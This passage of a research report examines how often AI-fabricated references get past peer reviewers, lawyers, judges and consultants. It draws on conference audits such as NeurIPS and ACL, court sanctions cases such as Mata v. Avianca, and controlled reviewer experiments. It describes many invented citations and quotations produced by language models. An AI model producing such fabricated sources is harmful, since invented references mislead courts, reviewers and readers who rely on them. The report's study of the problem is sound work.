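| Columbia team, as reported by CIDRAP | Biomedical articles | 0.2% | The title is in no database; the software starts from an identifier |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security papers | 1.6% | No title is at least 90% similar |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology papers | 2.6% | No such paper, or at least two important details are wrong |
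| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers | About 5% (at least two fakes) | No such work, or a substantially different author list |

Some of these differences arise because the studies define a fake reference differently. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, whereas Russinovich and colleagues also counted a reference as fake if it paired a real title with a substantially different author list. Since models get authors wrong more often than titles, the broader definition could produce a much higher rate.

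Most affected papers contain only one or two fakes. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 papers (91%) did. Zhao and colleagues also found that the increase came mainly from papers where a small share of the references had no match. Some papers contain many more. Eleven of İlter's 13 fabricated references were in two surveys, and the Columbia team found a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references they verified were invented. But the median paper in Sakai and colleagues' study had 39 references, so a reviewer would usually have to notice one or two bad entries among about 40.

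A fake reference that gets through can also make later fakes harder to catch. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even if it has never found the works themselves. Sakai and colleagues found an entry for a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", which at least two published papers cite. An author or reviewer who searches for its title will find the entry and may take it as proof that the paper is real.

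### Why the figures for NeurIPS 2025 differ

Two groups have published very different figures for fabricated references in the papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The first group, GPTZero, sells software for detecting AI-written text and fabricated references, and it scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 fabricated references that a person had confirmed, from just over 50 papers, or about 1% of those scanned. Three to five experts had reviewed each of these papers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026). Some of the fakes were crude, including two attributed to "Firstname Lastname and Others".

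Russinovich and colleagues' figure of one paper in twenty is about five times GPTZero's, even though it leaves out papers with a single fake. The definitions don't explain this gap. Both count a real title with invented authors, and GPTZero's definition is arguably broader, since it includes a title that a model has paraphrased or a first name that it has guessed from an initial.

The main reason is probably that GPTZero published a list of confirmed examples, while Russinovich and colleagues tried to count every case. Shmatko and colleagues write that they found hundreds of fabricated references, but their list stops at 100. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) ran their own checker on 50 of the listed papers and reviewed its flags by hand. They found 36 fabricated references that GPTZero had not listed, so the list missed at least a quarter of the fakes in the papers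 it covered. It also leaves out any fakes in the other 4,800 or so papers.

The figure of one in twenty could be too high. Russinovich and colleagues call these references "likely hallucinated", and even a low false alarm rate matters when papers have long reference lists. The 50 papers that Stringhini and Blackburn checked averaged 53 references each. If software wrongly flagged 0.5% of genuine references and its mistakes were independent, about 3% of papers with 53 references would have two or more false flags. These papers would account for more than half of the one in twenty. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about one paper in 700 would have two or more.

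False alarms are unlikely to account for the whole figure. The software should make roughly as many mistakes on older papers, but Russinovich and colleagues found that the rate rose at several conferences after ChatGPT came out. The 1% from GPTZero's list is therefore best read as a minimum, and the true share of NeurIPS papers with at least one fake reference could well be several times higher.

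Publicity led to some corrections. By the time Stringhini and Blackburn ran their check, authors had fixed 26 of the 100 references on GPTZero's list in the official versions of their papers.

### Fakes that reviewers did catch

Reviewers notice some fabricated references. The Decoder reports that reviewers of "BrainMIND", a submission to ICLR 2026, found numerous fake citations, some with placeholder names such as "Jane Doe" among the authors.

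The best conference-wide evidence comes from ACL 2026, which received 12,148 submissions. The conference chairs write in *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026) that reviewers identified "many non-existent references" and that the organisers rejected those submissions. The conference then accepted 4,459 papers. Before publication, the chairs ran a checker on the final versions, and senior organisers confirmed each flagged reference by hand. They found more than 100 further papers that cited non-existent work. ACL announced in a separate statement that the chairs rejected these papers too, after their authors had received acceptances.

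Each of those papers had passed its reviewers, an area chair who weighed the reviews, and a senior area chair who made a recommendation. The papers make up just over 2% of those accepted, slightly below the 3.3% that Sakai and colleagues found in the main conference and Findings papers of EMNLP 2025.

The chairs don't say how many affected submissions the reviewers reported. If reviewers reported 50, they caught at most a third of all affected submissions, and if they reported 300, at most three quarters. These are upper limits because the final check covered only accepted papers, so the total leaves out any fakes that reviewers overlooked in papers they rejected for other reasons.

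Sakai and colleagues looked for the effect of review in another way, by running their software on submissions to these conferences as well as on accepted papers. They could do this because some authors agree to make their submissions public.

| | Public submissions with an unmatched title | Papers at the conference with an unmatched title |
|---|---|---|
| ACL 2025 | 30.3% | 17.7% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 24.3% | 18.8% |

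Most unmatched titles are false alarms. Sakai and colleagues checked the accepted papers with just one unmatched title and found a fake reference in only about 5% of them. Several unmatched titles in one paper are a much better sign of fabrication. Of the accepted papers with three or more, 57% contained a fake.

The difference between submissions and accepted papers remains among the more suspicious papers, those with at least three unmatched titles. In the two review rounds for ACL and EMNLP in 2025, 63 of the 2,726 public submissions (2.3%) met this threshold. Over both years of the study, 168 accepted papers met it. Even if all 168 were from 2025, they would be only 1.6% of that year's papers.

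Submissions with fake references therefore seem to have been less likely to be accepted, but this comparison has several weaknesses. Only about one submission in six was public in those two rounds, and authors who publish their submissions may differ from those who don't. Submissions to these conferences have line numbers in the margins, which may make the software misread more titles. Authors could also correct the references in accepted papers before publication. As Sakai and colleagues acknowledge, reviewers may have rejected the affected papers because they were poor in other ways.

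Another GPTZero investigation suggests that this happens often. The company scanned 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 and confirmed a fabricated reference in 50 of them, all of which had already been reviewed. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues list each paper's average rating in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*. Two papers averaged 8 out of 10 and would almost certainly have been accepted. Most averaged below 5, so they would probably have been rejected even if no reviewer had looked at the references. Rejecting weak papers can keep their invented references out of the published record, but a strong paper with one invented reference would still get through.

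The rate of 50 affected papers in 300 shouldn't be applied to the whole conference, because Esau and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 300. At that rate, the conference's roughly 20,000 submissions would include more than 3,000 with fakes, but Esau and colleagues expected to find only hundreds. ICLR later screened all submissions with software and several rounds of human checks, and rejected 779 for violations of all kinds. Authors withdrew another 5,042, some of which may also have contained fakes.

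### The count that is still missing

Calculating a catch rate for peer review requires knowing how many fabricated references a set of submissions contained and how many of those the reviewers reported. Some conference organisers now have a fair idea of the first number. Stringhini and Blackburn used their checker while chairing two conferences in 2025 and 2026, and looked up every flagged reference by hand. At ACSAC, a security conference, 8 of 408 submissions contained several fabricated references. At ICWSM, which covers social media research, 11 of 298 submissions had at least one. The two also report that the chairs of USENIX Security 2026 rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions in their first round for citing non-existent papers.

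These shares, from just under 2% to just under 4% of submissions, are about the same as the shares of accepted papers with fake references at ACL 2026 and EMNLP 2025. If review removed most affected papers, we would expect the share among accepted papers to be much lower. But the conferences differ in field and size, and their organisers used different checkers, so this is only weak evidence that review removes few affected papers.

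None of these organisers has published the second number. Stringhini and Blackburn rejected the affected papers at ACSAC without reporting whether any reviewer had noticed the fakes. Rejecting such papers early saves reviewers' time, but it prevents organisers from learning which fakes the reviewers would have caught. Organisers could get both numbers by running the checker when submissions arrive, withholding the results from reviewers until their reviews are in, and then counting how many confirmed fakes the reviews mention.

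Esau and colleagues write that "most" of the three to five reviewers of each affected ICLR paper missed the fake citation, which implies that some noticed it, but a subheading in the same article implies that all of them missed it. Settling the matter for their 50 papers would mean reading 150 to 250 reviews. Much of that material is already public because ICLR posts its reviews online, but nobody appears to have published a count.

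Such a tally of public reviews would understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer may tell only the area chair about a fake, or may give a paper a low score without mentioning its references. The tally would also leave out fakes that the checker missed, and if reviewers missed the same ones, their catch rate would look too high.

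## How have invented sources got past lawyers, judges and government advisers?

Invented sources have got past the lawyers who filed them, the lawyers on the other side and at least one trial judge. A court-appointed official nearly put some into an order. Opponents have caught many others, sometimes within days, but nobody knows what share they catch, because the public record is almost entirely of fakes that someone noticed. No opposing side checks reports by consultants and government bodies, and outsiders found the invented sources in them only after publication.

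Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier rulings, which they call authorities. They give the case name, the volume and page where the ruling appears, and often a quotation. A fabricated reference in a court filing usually cites a ruling that no court issued. Language models also attribute invented quotations to real rulings, and a reader who only confirms that the case exists will miss those.

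### The case that made the problem known

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers researched and wrote a response with ChatGPT, which invented several rulings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Kevin Castel describes how the invented rulings reached the court.

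The lawyer who wrote the response wasn't admitted to that court, so a colleague of more than 25 years signed and filed it. The colleague read it for flow and grammar but looked up none of the cases. The lawyer who wrote it looked for the full text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He assumed it was unpublished or hard to get, and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

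Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers filed a five-page reply in which they named seven rulings they could not find. Judge Castel searched too, failed to find several of the cases and ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies. Mata's lawyers filed excerpts that looked roughly like rulings. One of these, *Varghese*, begins as a claim about a man's wrongful death and turns into one about a passenger who missed a flight because the airline had overbooked it. Its docket, volume and page numbers belonged to other cases. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that it was not authentic. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

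Even people who knew the cases were fake could pass them on by accident. The lawyers who represented Mata's lawyers at the sanctions stage listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in their own brief, though they soon noticed and corrected the mistake.

### When the next reader missed them too

The first reader outside the firm caught the fakes in *Mata*, but did not in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), an employment dispute that reached the California Court of Appeal. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, but a few were not. The lawyer had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and admitted that he hadn't read the "enhanced" briefs before filing them.

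The opposing lawyers answered his arguments without mentioning the quotations, and appear to have learned of the problem only when the court ordered him to explain himself. Reading one of the cited rulings could have exposed it. The brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* at length on the rules for summary judgment, but the real ruling never mentions summary judgment. The judges fined the lawyer $10,000, payable to the court, but declined to make him pay the other side's lawyers as well, partly because those lawyers had not alerted the court.

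In *Lacey v. State Farm*, before the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), invented citations got past two law firms. A lawyer at the first firm used AI tools to outline a brief. Lawyers at the second wrote the brief from that outline without knowing where the research came from, and nobody at either firm seems to have checked the research. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way.

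Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master in a dispute over documents, read the brief. He found the authorities it cited persuasive, or "at least" intriguing, and looked up several of them on Westlaw, a legal database. One ruling, *Booth v. Allstate*, didn't exist. Another was real but didn't contain the long passage the brief quoted from it. About four hours after the brief arrived, he asked the lawyers to check both.

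They sent a new version that evening. It dropped the two items Wilner had named but kept about half a dozen other errors from the AI tools, which he learned about only after ordering one of the senior lawyers to review every citation personally. His first reading had therefore flagged two of about nine faulty citations, or roughly 22%. Court records seldom allow this calculation. The low rate probably reflects how many citations he opened more than how well he read them. He doesn't seem to have been suspicious when he began, and he might not have looked up the invented authorities if they had been less useful to the argument.

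State Farm's lawyers had no chance to catch the fakes first, because both sides filed their briefs at the same time. Wilner wrote that he had almost included the bogus material in an order. He rejected the briefs containing it and made the two firms that filed them pay $31,100, including about $26,100 for his own fees for dealing with the matter.

### Inventions in judges' own orders

A Georgia trial court cited two invented rulings in an order refusing to reopen a divorce. The wife had argued that her husband hadn't tried hard enough to find her before giving notice by publication. Judge Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, notes that the husband's lawyer had cited both rulings in an earlier filing and appears to have drafted the order as well. The trial court could therefore have noticed them in either document.

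The wife's side pointed out the fake cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. One of the invented cases was cited to support a request that the wife pay the lawyer's fees. The appeal court set the order aside, sent the case back for a new hearing and imposed a penalty of $2,500, the most it could. It made no finding about who had put the fake cases into the order.

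An invented case looks more trustworthy once a court has relied on it. In *Citation Laundering*, James Mixon (2026), the managing attorney of a California appeal court, uses the title phrase to describe how fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. Mixon was writing about a dog custody dispute that ended in $5,000 of sanctions. Google Scholar's entries for nonexistent papers can likewise make those papers look more trustworthy to academic readers.

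In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the mistakes. Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey securities case attributed false quotations to the defendants and to earlier rulings, and misstated the outcomes of some cited cases. Judge Henry Wingate's order, which paused a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools, misquoted the law and referred to four people who do not appear in the case. The committee doesn't list any nonexistent rulings, so the errors were mostly false statements about real sources.

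Neals (2025) later wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of his chambers. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity as a drafting assistant. Both judges said that someone had released an early draft before the usual reviews, which include checking citations with software. If so, the episodes reveal little about how well those reviews work, but they do show that the parties read the rulings closely. Defence lawyers wrote to Neals 22 days after his opinion came out, and Wingate replaced his order within three days, after the state's lawyers asked him to clarify it.

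Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft. Staff also print all the cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final version, which makes an invented case hard to miss because there would be no ruling to print.

### Relying on a barrister or an expert

Lawyers also rely on work by other specialists. A homeless man's legal team took Haringey council in London to court for not housing him while it reviewed his case. A junior barrister wrote the grounds for the claim and cited five rulings that don't exist. According to Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey*, the law centre that had hired the barrister did not routinely check barristers' citations, and it had not occurred to its staff that a barrister might cite a case that wasn't real.

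The council's solicitor couldn't find the five cases and wrote to the law centre. Two weeks later, after more searches with a barrister's help, he wrote again to say that they didn't exist. English rulings carry a unique number, and the number given for one of the five belonged to a case about a charity's business rates. The law centre replied with a letter, drafted by its own barrister, that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge then ordered the law centre and its barrister to pay the council £2,000 each.

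The barrister denied using AI for legal research, but accepted that she might have relied on AI summaries in internet search results without realising it. Sharp found no coherent explanation for the fakes, and concluded that the barrister had either included them deliberately or used AI tools. The barrister also disclosed a second incident, in which another barrister standing in for her at a county court hearing noticed invented cases in documents she had written and told the judge. A colleague on the same side can therefore catch a fake if they have to rely on it in court.

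An expert witness made a similar mistake in a Minnesota case about a state law against election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration that Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, had drafted with help from GPT-4o. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota noted in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) that the declaration cited two articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. The attorney general's office had filed it without noticing the errors.

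The lawyers challenging the law did notice. Expert Witness Profiler's *AI Use Casts Doubts on the Quality and Veracity* quotes their argument that a Google Scholar search found no article matching a citation to an author named Hwang. The judge accepted that Hancock had made an honest mistake but excluded the declaration, writing that the fake citations had shattered his credibility. Hancock normally uses software to check the references in his academic papers, but hadn't done so for the declaration.

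This case is the closest parallel to peer review, because the fakes were references to academic papers. The opposing lawyers knew the field far less well than Hancock did, but they caught at least one of his invented references with a search that any peer reviewer could have run.

The judge suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output. In *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), the law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly urges lawyers to review their experts' reports as carefully as their own briefs.

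### Who noticed, and how many cases there are

No published analysis seems to sort such cases by who noticed the invented sources. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) says only that opposing lawyers notice in some cases, whereas in *Lacey* the judge did. The cases above can be counted this way, but there are few of them.

| Case | Who missed the problem | Who caught it |
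|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | The lawyer who signed the filing | The opposing lawyers |
| *Noland* | The filing lawyer and the opposing lawyers | The appeal court |
| *Lacey* | Two law firms | The special master |
| *Shahid* | The trial court | The opposing side, on appeal |
| Neals's opinion | The judge's chambers | The defendants' lawyers |
| Wingate's order | The judge's chambers | The defendants' lawyers |
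| *Ayinde* | The law centre | The council's solicitor |
| *Kohls* | The expert and the attorney general's office | The opposing lawyers |

In six of the eight cases, one of the parties caught the problem. But these are prominent cases, and a random sample might look quite different.

The main list of cases is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. NPR (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025. By 10 October 2026 there were 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company. The list therefore grew more than tenfold in 15 months. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gave a count of 1,545 in early June 2026, so the list grew by about five cases a day between then and 10 October.

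Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists cases in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material invented by AI, and discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. Most entries involve fake citations, but some concern other AI-generated arguments. Charlotin also includes a few judicial decisions in which someone alleged the use of AI but nobody confirmed it.

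A fabricated reference therefore appears on the list only if a reader notices it and tells the court, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. A fake can go unrecorded if the parties settle, or if a lawyer withdraws the citation after a private letter. In the county court incident, the judge accepted assurances from the barrister and the head of her chambers and took the matter no further. It might never have become public if she hadn't told the higher court.

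The database includes only fakes that someone caught, so it can't be used to work out a catch rate. Even if it included every filing in which someone caught a fake, its 2,184 cases would imply about 240 missed filings at a catch rate of 90%, and almost 20,000 at 10%. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found.

The growth of the list is also hard to interpret. Lawyers may be filing more fakes, opponents and judges may be looking harder, or courts may have become more willing to write about what they find.

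To measure the catch rate, a researcher could draw a random sample of briefs from closed cases, look up every authority and check whether the opponent or the court had objected to the fabricated ones. Nobody seems to have done this, although court records are often public and software could do the first round of searching.

### Reports that have no opponent

Government and consulting reports also rely on citations to look authoritative, but few readers have a reason to check them. The reports that became scandals were all published before anyone outside the organisation flagged the invented sources.

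In May 2025 the US presidential Make America Healthy Again Commission published a report on children's health. The report had "garbled or fabricated" footnotes, according to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI*. Journalists at the news site NOTUS discovered that several of the cited studies did not exist, partly by contacting the researchers named as their authors. A named author's denial is much stronger evidence that a paper doesn't exist than a failed search.

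A personal connection also exposed the fakes in a 2025 report on automated welfare penalties that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. The department that had commissioned the report accepted it and put it online. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed a citation to a book by a law professor whose work he knew. He had never heard of the book, and it didn't exist. Deloitte issued a corrected version and repaid part of its fee.

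KPMG's report on AI and customer service, *Total Experience*, stayed online for more than seven months. It was published in late October 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), and GPTZero, which also found fakes in conference papers, published its findings on 12 June 2026. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says that the *Financial Times* verified the errors. KPMG's report also made false claims about how four organisations used AI, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, and all four disputed them. KPMG withdrew the report, according to Tech Edition's *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies*.

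News reports differ on how bad KPMG's citations were. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* says that 40 of the 45 citation titles were fake. Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI* gives a breakdown of the same findings:

| Citations in the KPMG report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 11% |
| A real source with a paraphrased title or some false details | 28 | 62% |
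| Too vague or flawed to identify | 12 | 27% |

Most of the citations seem to trace back to something real. Some of the 28 may have only metadata errors, while others may be garbled enough to count as fabricated under a strict rule. GPTZero thinks an AI search tool supplied them, because a person wouldn't consistently paraphrase titles or mistake topics for authors. According to the AI Incident Database, nobody has confirmed how much KPMG used AI.

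GPTZero has found similar problems at the other two of the four largest accounting and consulting firms. The OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) describes four PwC reports, published between 2024 and 2026, with fake footnotes and fabricated citations. Going Concern mentions an EY report from Canada that cited made-up sources. GPTZero gains publicity by finding such errors at famous firms, so these cases don't show how common the problem is across consulting. But they do show that a report with mostly faulty citations could get through whatever internal review the firms had.

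Nobody outside the firms knows who checked these consulting reports before publication, or whether internal reviewers had removed other fakes. Court rulings often record who read a document and what each person did with it, but public accounts of these reports rarely cover more than who found the errors.

### Do courts catch more than peer reviewers?

We might expect courts to catch a larger share of fabricated references. Opposing lawyers have an incentive to look for fakes, and judges can fine a lawyer who files one or report the lawyer to a professional regulator. A real ruling is also quick to look up, because it is usually in a database that lawyers on both sides can search, and its number or page reference shows exactly where to find it.

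The known cases are consistent with this. Avianca's lawyers took two weeks to find the invented citations and Wilner took one afternoon, whereas many invented references in journals had been in print for months or years before an audit found them. But this comparison includes only court cases in which someone noticed the fakes. A fake filed in 2023 and still unnoticed would not be counted, so detection in court may be slower than these cases suggest.

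*Noland* is the clearest evidence that having an opposing lawyer doesn't ensure fabrications are caught. The brief contained 21 false quotations, and the opposing lawyers had a strong reason to attack it and access to the cited rulings. They won without catching the fabrications because the appeal was weak. A lawyer who can win by answering the arguments has little need to look up each quotation. Fakes may be least likely to be caught in filings like that one, where the argument would fail even if every citation were real. They may do more harm where the argument is persuasive and the judge adopts it, as in *Shahid*.

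A quick lookup also shows only whether a case exists. The invented quotations in *Noland* were mostly attributed to real rulings, so a search for the name and page number would have found a match. To catch the fakes, a reader would have had to search those rulings for the quoted words. Courts' advantage is therefore probably greatest for rulings that don't exist and smaller for invented quotations and unsupported citations.

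Sanctions fall on the person who filed the fake, so they may lead lawyers to check their own work, but they don't directly make anyone else better at catching fakes. The reward for an opponent who does the checking is modest. Haringey council received £4,000 in total. In *Noland*, the judges refused to award payment to the opposing lawyers but said that such payments would be appropriate in some cases, which may give others a reason to report fakes.

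Sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing fabricated citations. The *Noland* judges published their ruling in September 2025 expressly as a warning. Within three months, California appeal courts dealt with more fabricated authorities in *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (2025) and *Shayan v. Shakib* (2025), although the lawyers may have written those briefs before the warning. Some penalties are small. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered the lawyer to take a three-hour course on AI, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers who file fabricated citations sometimes win because they were right on the merits.

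Newer rules mostly require writers to check their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 change to one US state's court rules that requires verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and are cited accurately. It also cites research that found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from specialist legal research tools, so users of professional products still need to check. In England, the *Ayinde* judges told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take "practical and effective measures", as quoted in New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). US federal judges have had interim guidance on AI since July 2025, and Senator Charles Grassley calls for formal rules for them as well in *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

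A duty to check is easy to ignore, as it was before AI. Lawyers already had to read the cases they cited, and the lawyers in *Mata*, *Noland* and *Lacey* did not. Requiring them to supply each ruling would make the omission visible to the opponent and the judge. Wingate's chambers now does this for its own orders. Castel demanded copies in *Mata*, but the lawyers supplied invented text, so a link to an official database would be safer than a copy.

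## What do controlled tests show about reviewers' ability to spot errors and fakes?

No published experiment appears to have planted fabricated references in a manuscript, brief, essay or AI answer and measured how many of them experts caught. So there is no measured catch rate or false alarm rate for journal reviewers, lawyers, clinicians, librarians or university markers. The closest experiments either tested experts on a different question or showed the fakes to the general public. In older experiments that planted errors of method in research papers, peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors on average.

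### Tests that used invented references

Abani, Volk and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, came closest to a direct test. They took three recent papers from their own department and used ChatGPT to write an alternative abstract and introduction for each. When they requested 15 supporting references, ChatGPT sometimes produced only advice to consult a database, but it generated the references when they requested "fictitious" ones. Thirteen board-certified veterinary neurologists then compared each AI version with the human one, reading the abstracts first and then the introductions and reference lists. The researchers asked them not to use the internet, books or papers.

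| Topic | Picked out the AI abstract | Picked out the AI version after seeing the introduction and references |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs that detect the coronavirus by scent (less familiar) | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| A form of meningitis in dogs (highly familiar) | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Cannabinoid receptors (moderately familiar) | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

The invented references may have helped, but the specialists saw them as part of a whole introduction, so we can't separate their effect from that of the text. The only reason one specialist gave for suspecting a manuscript was its "generic references", because surnames like Davis, Johnson and Smith seemed a bit random. But the specialist added that the list still looked potentially legitimate, and found it hard to assess because the references came from outside their field.

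Luck could also explain part of the result. Each test used only two manuscripts, and if 13 people guessed between them, nine or more would be right about 13% of the time. The task was easier than a reviewer's usual one, since every reference in one list was invented and every reference in the other was real. In a typical paper with invented references, a reviewer has to find one or two fakes among about 40 references.

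Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, planted bad references at random, but tested the public rather than expert reviewers. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on topics such as gun control and adult vaccines. Some participants saw the answers without references, and others saw them with references that were either valid or broken, invalid or hallucinated. Participants rated how accurate, believable and trustworthy each answer was, among other things.

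Adding references made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them. The increase was the same whether or not the references were valid. Participants weren't asked to check the references, so the experiment shows how ordinary readers react to the presence of references but provides little evidence about whether an expert could recognise a bad one.

### Errors planted in papers under review

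Medical journals were testing their reviewers with planted errors long before language models existed. Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to that number. Nor did the results differ significantly for a group that didn't know it was in a study.

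A larger experiment at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, also tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers about randomised trials. They told the reviewers that the papers were part of a study. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a day of training, some received a package to work through at home, and a control group got neither. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later reported the averages across all 607 reviewers. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of peer review.

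| Test paper | Errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee's paper | 8 weaknesses | 2 | 25% |
| *BMJ*, first paper | 9 major errors | 2.58 | 29% |
| *BMJ*, second paper | 9 major errors | 2.71 | 30% |
| *BMJ*, third paper | 9 major errors | 3.0 | 33% |

Training had a small effect that didn't clearly last. On the second paper, reviewers who had used the home package found an average of 3.14 major errors, those who had attended the training day found 2.96, and the control group found 2.13. On the third paper, about six months later, the differences were smaller and no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for how well each reviewer had done at the start.

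These averages probably understate what the reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer recalls receiving a *BMJ* test paper with eight planted errors, without knowing it was a test. The reviewer listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. Schroter and colleagues also suspected that some reviewers stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper. Even in the control group, 76% correctly recommended rejecting the second paper, so reviewers can reach the right decision about a paper while leaving most of its errors out of their reports.

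Reviewers also seem to check results they like less carefully. Seth Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon at the University of Washington, sent two versions of a made-up trial to more than 200 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. One version reported that a treatment worked better and the other found no difference, but both had the same methods section and the same five planted errors. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that reviewers of the no-difference version were at least twice as likely to catch any of the errors. At one of the journals, 98% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 71% for the no-difference version.

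None of these experiments seems to have included an invented source. Schroter and colleagues describe all 14 of the *BMJ* errors as methodological. Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which more than 60% of those who rejected the paper pointed out. A reviewer who understands trials can spot that kind of error by reading the paper. An invented reference may look normal, but anyone can check it with a search engine, even without understanding trials.

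The share of planted errors that reviewers find is therefore a poor estimate of how often they catch fake references. It probably overstates the rate for reviewers who receive the usual instructions, which rarely mention checking that sources exist, and could greatly understate it for reviewers who look up every entry.

### Recognising AI writing and false statements

Experts did better in an experiment at a 2023 conference on decision-making. Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating science*, had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) invent 20 studies and write an abstract for each, then mixed these with abstracts that researchers had submitted about real work. The 217 reviewers each received four abstracts and knew that an AI model had written one of them, but not which one. They rated how likely each abstract was to be AI-written on a scale from 0 to 10, and the invented studies averaged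 6.69 and the real ones 2.73. They also rated the invented studies much lower for quality.

GPT-4 answered the same questions as the reviewers and couldn't tell the two kinds apart. GPTZero, an AI text detector, did better than the human reviewers.

The reviewers had help that they wouldn't normally have, because they knew how many AI abstracts to expect and each one came from a generic request for a study in some subfield. Abani and colleagues instead gave ChatGPT the title and keywords of a real paper, which may be why their specialists found the AI abstracts harder to recognise. Current models also write much better than GPT-3.5. Above all, recognising an AI model's style doesn't tell reviewers whether a paper's sources are invented. Researchers may use a model to polish a paper whose references are all real, or write the text themselves and include references that a model supplied.

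In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice false statements and whether a warning helps. Each of 419 online participants rated 18 ChatGPT answers: six accurate, six with subtle fabrications and six with obvious ones. In one example, the subtle version changed the colour white to pale violet, and the obvious one changed it to neon green. For about half the participants, each answer appeared beside a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

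| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle fabrications rated inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious fabrications rated inaccurate | 48% | 57% |
| Average accuracy rating of genuine answers (out of 5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |

Two of the five points on the scale counted as a correct detection, so a participant who clicked at random would have detected 40% of the fabrications. Even after a warning, participants detected a smaller share of the subtle fabrications than that, which suggests that they tended to believe what they read. The warning did not measurably lower their opinion of genuine answers, so it probably caused few extra false alarms.

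These participants were members of the public judging general-knowledge answers, and they spent about 13 minutes on all 18, which left little time to look anything up. The difference between subtle and obvious fabrications may still apply to references. A chimeric reference with a real subject and venue resembles the subtle kind, and an author named "Firstname Lastname" the obvious kind.

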